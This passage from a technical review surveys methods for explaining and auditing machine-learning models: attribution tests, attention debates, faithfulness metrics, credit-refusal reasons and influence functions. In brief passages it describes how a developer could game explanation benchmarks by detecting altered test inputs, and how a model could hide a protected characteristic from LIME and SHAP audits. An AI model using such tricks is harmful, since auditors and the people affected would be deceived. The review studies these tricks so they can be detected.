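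Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model should change its explanation, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Their position seems right, because a map that changes a great deal may still be noise, although one that never responds to the weights is unfit for debugging a model. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages out the noise, and the other measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random.

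Researchers still use the test with these cautions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that scrambling the last three layers of an image classifier left the maps of one new method, SplitLRP, almost identical, with a rank correlation near 1.00. The test cannot show whether SplitLRP's maps don't depend on what the network learned in those layers or mostly reflect the layers below them, which the test left unchanged.

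In a later talk, *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, Adebayo judges explanations by their agreement with the effect of removing features. By that standard, he says, the evidence consistently shows that post-hoc explanations of large networks trained in the usual way are unfaithful.

### Attention weights

Attention, the disputed built-in explanation, is a component of many language-processing networks. It takes a list of numbers hᵢ for each word i and combines the lists into a weighted average:

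c = Σ aᵢ hᵢ, where the weights aᵢ are positive and sum to 1

The rest of the network takes c as input. If the word "terrible" in a film review has an attention weight of 0.6, that does not necessarily mean the model based 60% of its verdict on that word.

In 2019 Jain and Wallace tested this reading on networks trained to classify and answer questions about text. The attention weights often correlated poorly with gradients. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found substantially different attention weights that left the prediction essentially unchanged when the rest of the network was kept fixed. They concluded from this that attention weights do not explain predictions.

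This can happen because moving weight between two words with nearly the same list of numbers barely changes c. In the recurrent networks they studied, which read a text word by word, each list also contains information about the surrounding words. A weight of 0.6 at the position of "terrible" therefore applies to that information as well as to the word itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that attention weights cannot vary freely, because training sets them together with the rest of the network. They trained whole new networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention, rather than swapping weights input by input. They then gave each network's attention weights to a simpler model that could not learn its own. The original weights helped this model more, so they held information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace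 had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) summarizes their point as saying that whether attention is an explanation depends on how "explanation" is defined.

The two results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction often does not depend on the particular attention weights displayed, which counts against presenting those weights as a faithful explanation of that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are not arbitrary, so they are a reasonable clue to which features are generally relevant to a network's predictions.

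### What complete attributions cannot reveal

The attributions from integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the change in the model's score, which seems an improvement on the gradient. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this property has a drawback. Like the saturating model, two other models score 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. One scores x/2, and the other rises as 2x until x = 1 and then falls as 3 − x.

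| Model | Slightly raising x from 2 makes the score | Gradient at 2 | Integrated gradients at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | stay the same | 0 | 1 |
| x/2 | rise | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2x, then 3 − x | fall | −1 | 1 |

The attribution is 1 in every row because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference of 1, and there is only one feature. The attribution alone doesn't show whether raising x would help, hurt or do nothing.

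The theorem generalises this example. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours near the input, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". For any rule that decides from the attribution alone,

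specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the other behaviour is present. A user who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is interested in, and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. One can then pick any local behaviour and adjust the model farther away until the attribution equals any chosen number. Attributions can therefore be the same for models that behave in opposite ways near the input, and different for models that behave the same way there.

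The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so attributions could still work well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the score and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images no method beat guessing by much, though those tests were about single pixels, which seldom matter on their own.

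Despite the theorem, attributions divide up the difference from the baseline, which is all that completeness guarantees, and they answer the user's questions exactly if the model is linear. The gradient remains reliable for sufficiently small changes. Users can also skip attributions and query the model directly. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose score cannot change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

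Later papers have misdescribed the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it shows completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients and SHAP both have these two properties. Their own theorem, which they checked by computer, concerns rankings of features by overall importance to a model. When two features are strongly correlated, retraining the model with a different random seed can switch which one it relies on more. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then switch too, so a stable ranking has to treat the two as tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models cut the reversals to below 1%, but the average does not describe any one model.

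### Stability when the prediction stays the same

Attributions can also change when the model stays fixed but the image is slightly altered. Earlier stability tests often counted such a change as a fault even if the alteration had changed the prediction, in which case the explanation should change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) avoids this by keeping only pairs of images that the model puts in the same category. It tests four methods on four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets. The alterations are a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, added noise and heavy compression.

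The filter removed most of the pairs. On average, the prediction stayed the same in 34.5% of cases after noise was added and 30.9% after rotation, but in only 1.0% after compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after shifting. The paper reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, which conflicts with these figures because it is higher than the reported ranges for the five alterations allow. The networks were also poorly matched to two of the datasets, which made their predictions unusually fragile.

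The suite compares the maps from each surviving pair in three ways. The results for ImageNet were:

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 values | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients at randomly chosen points between baselines and the input. The rank correlations here are on the usual scale, where 0 means no relation. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale them so that 0.5 means no relation. Their 0.60 for integrated gradients therefore corresponds to a weak correlation of 0.21. The same rescaling raises the combined scores, which average the three measures.

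Grad-CAM ranked first for stability on every combination of network and dataset. Part of its lead comes from its coarse grid, which blurs away small disturbances. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, and a method that returned the same map for every photograph would get a perfect stability score.

The suite also compares maps position by position without turning the rotated one back, so a map that correctly followed a bird to its new place in the picture would score lower. The lower combined score for rotation and shifting (0.50, against 0.56 for brightening and noise) is therefore weak evidence that the explanations became less reliable.

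## Measuring whether feature explanations are faithful

Researchers test whether a feature explanation is faithful by changing the input and comparing the model's response with what the explanation implies. They differ in what they change and what they count as a good result, and these choices can determine which explanation looks best.

### Keeping or deleting the highlighted features

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests for rationales that researchers still use. If s is the model's score for the class it predicted, x is the input and R is the rationale, then

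sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the model is given only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the rationale is removed from the input, so higher is better.

The loan applicant with all three features has a risk of 70%. The two tests give these results, in percentage points:

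| Rationale | Risk with only these features | Sufficiency | Risk without these features | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| High debt | 10% | 60 | 70% | 0 |
| High debt, new account | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 70% | 0 | 10% | 60 |
| All three | 70% | 0 | 10% | 60 |

The missed payment passes the sufficiency test because it produces the 70% score by itself, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the debt and the new account still produce that score without it. Adding the high debt to the rationale makes it pass both tests, because the new account alone doesn't produce the score. The missed payment and the new account would pass just as well, and neither pair shows the applicant that the debt matters only in combination with the new account. A rationale that names every feature always passes the sufficiency test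 and usually does well on the comprehensiveness test, so a fair comparison needs rationales of equal length.

Methods such as LIME give every word a number instead of selecting a few. DeYoung and colleagues therefore took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words under each method, ran both tests on each selection, and averaged the results. They also measured how well each ranking matched the passages that people had marked as evidence. For a classifier of film reviews, the results were:

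| Method of ranking words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with people's marks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Of the three methods, attention matched people's marks best but had the lowest comprehensiveness, so the most plausible ranking was the least faithful by this measure. A random order is needed for comparison because deleting even randomly chosen words can lower a score. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention did worse than random order on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

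### Predicting the size of the change

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the ranking or selection of features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also tests the numbers in a feature attribution:

INFD = E[ ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

Here φ is the attribution and I lists how much the tester changes each feature. The product φ · I is the change in the score that the attribution implies, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. E averages over the changes the tester chooses. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means the attribution matches every change tested.

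For the loan applicant, removing a feature means changing a 1 ("yes") to a 0 ("no"). The table compares three attributions, listed in the order missed payment, high debt, new account:

| Attribution | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Shapley values: 40, 10, 10 | 600 | 0 |
| All credit to the new account: 0, 0, 60 | 1,200 | 0 |

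If the tester removes one feature at a time, the score never changes, so by this test occlusion is perfect and the Shapley values are wrong. Removing all three features together lowers the score by 60 points, so any three attributions that sum to 60 count as perfect, even if they give all the credit to the new account.

Yeh and colleagues proved that the explanation with the best infidelity score depends on how the features are changed. Removing one feature at a time makes occlusion the best possible explanation, changing one feature slightly makes the gradient best, and removing random sets of features drawn with KernelSHAP's weights makes Shapley values best. They saw this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. For photographs, they suggested removing square patches, since deleting scattered pixels loses little information. But the result also means that infidelity cannot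 settle whether occlusion or Shapley values are more faithful, because the choice of changes largely determines which scores better.

### Inputs the model has never met

All three tests run the model on altered inputs, which may look nothing like its training data. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how a developer could exploit this by adding a component that detects whether a text is intact or cut up for a test, and adjusting the model's output only for the cut-up texts. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention rationales from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of rationales made of random words from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

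The problem also arises without cheating. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the first classifier's unfamiliarity with such photographs rather than from the loss of information.

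Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method under study, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall more steeply. The researchers trained five networks for each condition on three large image datasets.

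By this measure, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were all worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge detector that does not use the network. SmoothGrad did not help, but squaring its noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, helped a lot. These two variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

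The main objection to ROAR is that the networks it tests are not the network that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects more specifically that because ROAR measures a series of retrained models, it shows how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

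A retrained model can stay accurate without a feature that the original model relied on. Suppose a lender's model uses only debt, and most people with a new account also have high debt. A model retrained without the debt column can use the new account as a stand-in, so its accuracy may fall only a little. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can hide a loss in this way, so they measure accuracy at several levels of removal to reveal it through a sudden drop.

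Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data also illustrates the objection. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked them in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 uninformative features were gone. They take this as proof that retraining is needed. But their recipe adds one shared random disturbance to all 16 features, and the best linear model uses the uninformative ones to subtract it, so the original model did rely on them. ROAR correctly identified which features carried information about the label, but the test without retraining came closer to showing which features the model used.

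Retraining suits data attribution better than feature attribution, because the definition of influence involves retraining. ROAR is a reasonable way to find which features carry information, but it is weak evidence about why a particular model made a particular prediction. It can also fail to distinguish between methods. Katakam ran it on two real datasets, about income and credit card default, using each method's average ranking of the features. The areas under the five methods' accuracy curves differed by less than 0.01. LIME, which had the worst ranking of the five on the artificial data with interacting features, came first on the credit card data.

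### Planting the right answer

Researchers can also build a task whose relevant features are known in advance. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the usual ways to do this: computing labels from a known formula, composing images from simple shapes, hiding a trigger that changes the prediction, and pasting several pictures into a grid, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon. Researchers then check whether the explanation points to the planted features.

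These tests assume that an accurate model has learned the intended rule. The catalogue therefore relays the advice to score only predictions that are correct and confident. Katakam follows the part about correctness, because a network that gets an answer wrong may have used features other than those in the formula.

Excluding wrong answers does not fully solve the problem. Katakam's labels contained random noise, yet the networks fitted their training data with 100% accuracy, but reached only about 84% on new data from the two nonlinear tasks. To fit the noisy labels, the networks must have learned something besides the rule, and they may have used the pure noise features to do so. If they did, some of the credit that the explanation methods gave to those features was faithful to the networks, even though the networks were badly trained.

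Some benchmarks instead compare explanations with human annotations, such as the part of a picture that contains the object. The DFKI catalogue treats this as a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a model can reach the right label through a shortcut or through valid evidence that the annotators missed.

### Steering a language model

Researchers with access to a model's internals do not need a planted rule, because they can change an internal feature and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal numbers into a longer list in which few entries are active at once. Many of the entries correspond to recognisable concepts.

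Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to predict from these entries whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score the entries. They then raised each of 116 entries in turn and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. With a linear classifier, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effect and −0.054 with its direction. With a small neural network instead, the correlations were 0.279 and −0.157. Neither correlation with direction was statistically significant.

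These low figures have at least two causes besides any fault in SHAP. SHAP explained the small classifier, while steering changed GPT-2, so the comparison also depends on how well the classifier represents GPT-2. Averaging also weakens the direction result. The sign of a SHAP value depends partly on whether an entry is more or less active than usual, so positive and negative values can cancel across reviews. The linear classifier's raw weights, which do not have this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effect. SHAP scores for individual reviews predicted direction better than averaged scores did, but their correlations were only about 0.09 to 0.14.

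In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and tested whether attribution methods could pick out the entries whose activity had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the chance that a method ranked a changed entry above an unchanged one was 0.792, where guessing would give 0.5. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the chance was only 0.520. The methods may therefore be unreliable for judging whether something missing from an input caused the output.

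### How often the methods disagree

Data scientists usually have several explanations to choose from and no planted answer to check them against. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with methods such as LIME and SHAP. 22 of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They meant that the methods listed different top features, ordered them differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They did not count differences in the numbers themselves as disagreement, since 24 of the 25 thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

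Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two methods share three of their top five features, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions of this measure also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign. In a comparison of six explanation methods on four datasets, the methods often disagreed across many kinds of model and data.

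They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Explanation methods can agree without being faithful to the model, because methods that share an assumption can make the same errors. In the GPT-2 experiment with the neural network classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than they correlated with the effects of steering.

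An accurate model does not guarantee good explanations. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion on 32 datasets, and compared cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. Explanation quality depended mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, and did not always improve with the models' accuracy.

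El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, found that faithfulness scores can change even when accuracy does not. They fine-tuned LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, on human rights cases, with and without a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty did not change classification performance, but it worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs. A penalty built from randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect. SHAP may have become worse at finding the important words, or the model may have become worse at reading fragments of text, and sufficiency cannot distinguish the two.

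### Why the tests rank explanations differently

Shanklin and colleagues looked for the source of these conflicts by writing eight published criteria in a common form. Each criterion fixes which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's score on each one, and how to aggregate the assessments into a single number. Four of the eight are:

| Criterion | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
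|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen changes | Gap between the implied and actual change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The fall in score, paired with the features' summed attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in score, where larger is better | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in score, where smaller is better | None needed |

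ROAR does not fit this form, because it changes the model as well as the input.

To show how much these choices matter, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and three attributions for one of its predictions. Each attribution scores best on a different criterion. The first has an infidelity of 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the others, but ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

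The conflict remains even when every number is exact, so Shanklin and colleagues reject the explanation that the criteria measure the same thing with different amounts of error. They think all eight criteria share one idea of faithfulness, that an explanation's claim about the model should be correct. But this idea doesn't specify what the explanation claims. A list of features could have either of the meanings that comprehensiveness and sufficiency test, or it could mean that those features have the largest shares of the credit. A tester has to decide which meaning is intended, and that depends on how the explanation will be used.

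### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to American credit-refusal notices, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires and a federal rule, Regulation B, governs in detail. They report that the rule's official interpretation requires accurate reasons and forbids a creditor that uses a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation does not require any one method of choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A creditor may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the passing mark.

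The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, said in 2022 that these duties apply fully to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule removed other parts of Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues report that neither change affected the requirement to give accurate reasons.

The test case is a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice to the applicant names the factors with the largest shares.

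The choice of reference changes the reasons. In the loan example, a reference applicant with none of the three features gives the same 40, 10 and 10 as before. If the reference applicant instead has a new account but no missed payment or high debt, their risk is also 10%, but the credit becomes 30 for the missed payment, 30 for the high debt and 0 for the new account. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One of the two official examples uses such a reference. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, although its published illustration uses a much stronger profile.

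Explanations are harder to judge when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a credit applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are therefore 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed problems.

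Different criteria select different notices for this applicant:

| Reasons named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sum of the falls from correcting each one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **4** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, credit use | 6.5 | **7** | 7 |
| Credit history, credit use | 5.5 | 4 | **8** |

Shanklin and colleagues leave open which of these considerations should prevail. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the real basis of their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their records. These two purposes may conflict. For an applicant who wants to improve, comprehensiveness seems the most useful of the three columns. It identifies the two corrections that together lower the score the most, and it also works in the original loan example, where no single correction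 helps. But it includes only one of two problems that matter as a pair, so an applicant whose credit history entry contains a mistake may never check it.

### The case for a single criterion

DeYoung and colleagues declined to favour any one metric and called their public rankings a "results board" rather than a leaderboard. Rawal and colleagues think this openness has held the field back, and that users facing contradictory explanations need clear guidance. They propose three principles for measuring local explanations. A measure should not rank the same explanation best for every input or for every model, and its rankings should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

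They argue that the common measures each break at least one of these principles. For a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, many benchmarks treat the weights as the correct explanation for every input, and score an explanation by whether its ranking and signs match. Any explanation that gives both features positive numbers, with the first larger, then gets a perfect score. The same explanation would also get a perfect score for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, which barely uses its second feature. Measures that alter the input break the third principle, because the altered records may be impossible.

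Rawal and colleagues therefore propose AXE, which scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real records. A dishonest developer can build a model that uses a protected characteristic for real people but not for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so that their explanations don't reveal its use. AXE detected this deception in experiments by Rawal and colleagues.

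The first two principles are sound minimum requirements, and the third rightly guards against the kind of manipulation that can raise comprehensiveness scores. But a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. In the example of the lender whose model uses only debt, someone who knew only that an applicant had a new account could guess "high risk" and be right nine times out of ten. An explanation that named only the new account would therefore do well on a test of prediction, although changing that feature would never change the score. AXE is useful for judging whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output, but a notice that has to state which features the lender actually scored needs a test that changes the features.

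## Tracing a prediction to training data by influence

A lender could delete past loans from the training data and retrain its model to find out which loans led it to give an applicant a 70% risk. The leave-one-out influence of a single training example z is the change in the score s(q) for an input q when the lender retrains the model without z.

Computing every influence this way requires retraining the model once per training example, which is infeasible for a large dataset. Influence functions estimate all of the influences from a single trained model.

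### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning.

Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The loss L measures how badly the model does on one example, and n is the number of examples. Instead of deleting z outright, suppose we give it a little extra weight ε. The new best parameters θ_ε minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and since the slope is zero at a minimum,

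∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. If ε is small, θ_ε lies close to θ̂. We can then approximate each gradient by its value at θ̂ plus its rate of change times the distance moved, Δ = θ_ε − θ̂. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because training had already reached the minimum, and terms that multiply ε by Δ are small enough to ignore. That leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

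H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which records how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift in the parameters by the gradient of the score gives the estimate:

change in s(q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇s(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) measures how strongly the loss on the deleted example pushes the parameters to change. It is small if the model already predicts the example well and large if the model predicts it poorly. H⁻¹ accounts for how much the loss on the other training examples rises when the parameters change. ∇s(q) measures how much each parameter matters for this particular input.

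Suppose a lender's model has only two parameters, a default rate for salaried applicants and another for self-employed ones. The lender has 90 past loans to salaried applicants and 10 to self-employed ones, and 70% of each group defaulted. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for a loan is the predicted rate minus the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment). The Hessian's diagonal entries are 0.9 for the salaried rate and 0.1 for the self-employed rate, which are each group's share of the loans.

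| Deleted loan | ∇L(z) | H⁻¹ | Estimated change in that group's risk | Actual change after recalculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, defaulted | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.33 points | −0.34 points |
| Self-employed, defaulted | −0.3 | 10 | −3.0 points | −3.3 points |
| Self-employed, repaid | 0.7 | 10 | +7.0 points | +7.8 points |

The two defaults have loss gradients of equal size, but the self-employed one has nine times the influence because only nine other loans help determine the self-employed rate. The repaid loan has even more influence because the model gave repayment a low probability. For a self-employed applicant, the component of ∇s(q) for the salaried rate is zero, so salaried loans have no influence on that score.

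Koh and Liang used a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s to show why influence estimates need the Hessian. Without it, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the prediction. Many of them actually harmed it, because training on them fitted the model to 7s that look different from the test image.

They also used the method to debug a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed most of the children from its training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

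### The assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Neural networks usually have many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal. The estimate also assumes that deleting an example changes the parameters so little that a straight-line approximation holds.

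Koh and Liang found that the estimates still worked on a small network that broke these assumptions. For its 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after deleting each image they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again, which made the test easier.

The reason is in Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, who divided the gap between influence estimates and full retraining into five parts:

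- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the estimate describes a small move from the trained ones.
- Damping acts as a penalty that keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining also shows the effect of training for longer.
- The straight-line approximation adds error.
- So does the approximate solution for the inverse Hessian.

Across their tasks, the first three accounted for most of the gap, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions as they were.

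This is a good defence of influence functions for finding mislabelled data, but a weaker one for explaining predictions. Readers told that an article was responsible for a model's answer will probably assume that a model trained without the article would have answered differently, and the PBRF does not measure that.

### Cheaper approximations

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. The main methods for large models differ in what they leave out.

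| Method | What it uses in place of the inverse Hessian | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing | The resistance of other examples |
| TracIn | Nothing, but it adds up several saved versions of the model | The resistance of other examples, and the training steps between the saved versions |
| TRAK | A small matrix built from compressed gradients | The network's non-linearity and much of the detail in each gradient |
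| EK-FAC | A separate approximate block for each layer | Interactions between layers |

Gradient similarity takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient. A positive product means a training step on one would also have reduced the loss on the other. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few unusual examples have very large gradients and so get too much credit. Dividing each gradient by its length avoids this.

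Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which follows the training run instead of imagining a deletion. A training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size, so it lowers the loss on q by about η∇L(z)·∇L(q). Their practical version adds this up over saved checkpoints θ₁ to θₖ:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z; θᵢ) · ∇L(q; θᵢ)

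In the idealised version of TracIn, which uses every training step, the influences of all training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on q during training. This is similar to the completeness property of integrated gradients. TracIn also credits each near-copy of a text for the steps in which the model learned from it, whereas leave-one-out influence gives each copy almost no credit.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. It compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, then applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, dropping two terms that made little difference. Finally, it averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

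Compressing the gradients can change which training example TRAK ranks as most helpful. In an experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's choice with compressed gradients matched the reference in 68% of cases at 1,350 dimensions, 44% at 900 and 26% at 450. The linear approximation kept most of the ranking, with about 75% to 80% overlap among the top examples.

Of these methods, EK-FAC keeps the most of the Hessian. It approximates each layer's block as a product of two much smaller matrices, then corrects the scale of the result. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it on language models with at least 810 million parameters and checked the estimates against the PBRF rather than against retrained models. The researchers were tracing an AI assistant's responses, but the four models they studied were smaller than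 the assistant's. Since influence patterns changed with model size, they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

### Predicting models trained on random subsets

Looking at the top-ranked examples is a poor test of influence scores, because similar examples look convincing whether or not they affected the prediction. Park and colleagues therefore test whether the scores predict what happens when the training set changes.

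The linear datamodeling score measures how well attribution scores predict a model's output when it is trained on only part of the training set. One evaluation used 100 random halves of the training set, with five models trained on each. For a given input, the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in each half serves as a prediction of the average output of the five models trained on that half. The score for that input is the rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 actual averages, and the final score is the mean over 2,000 inputs.

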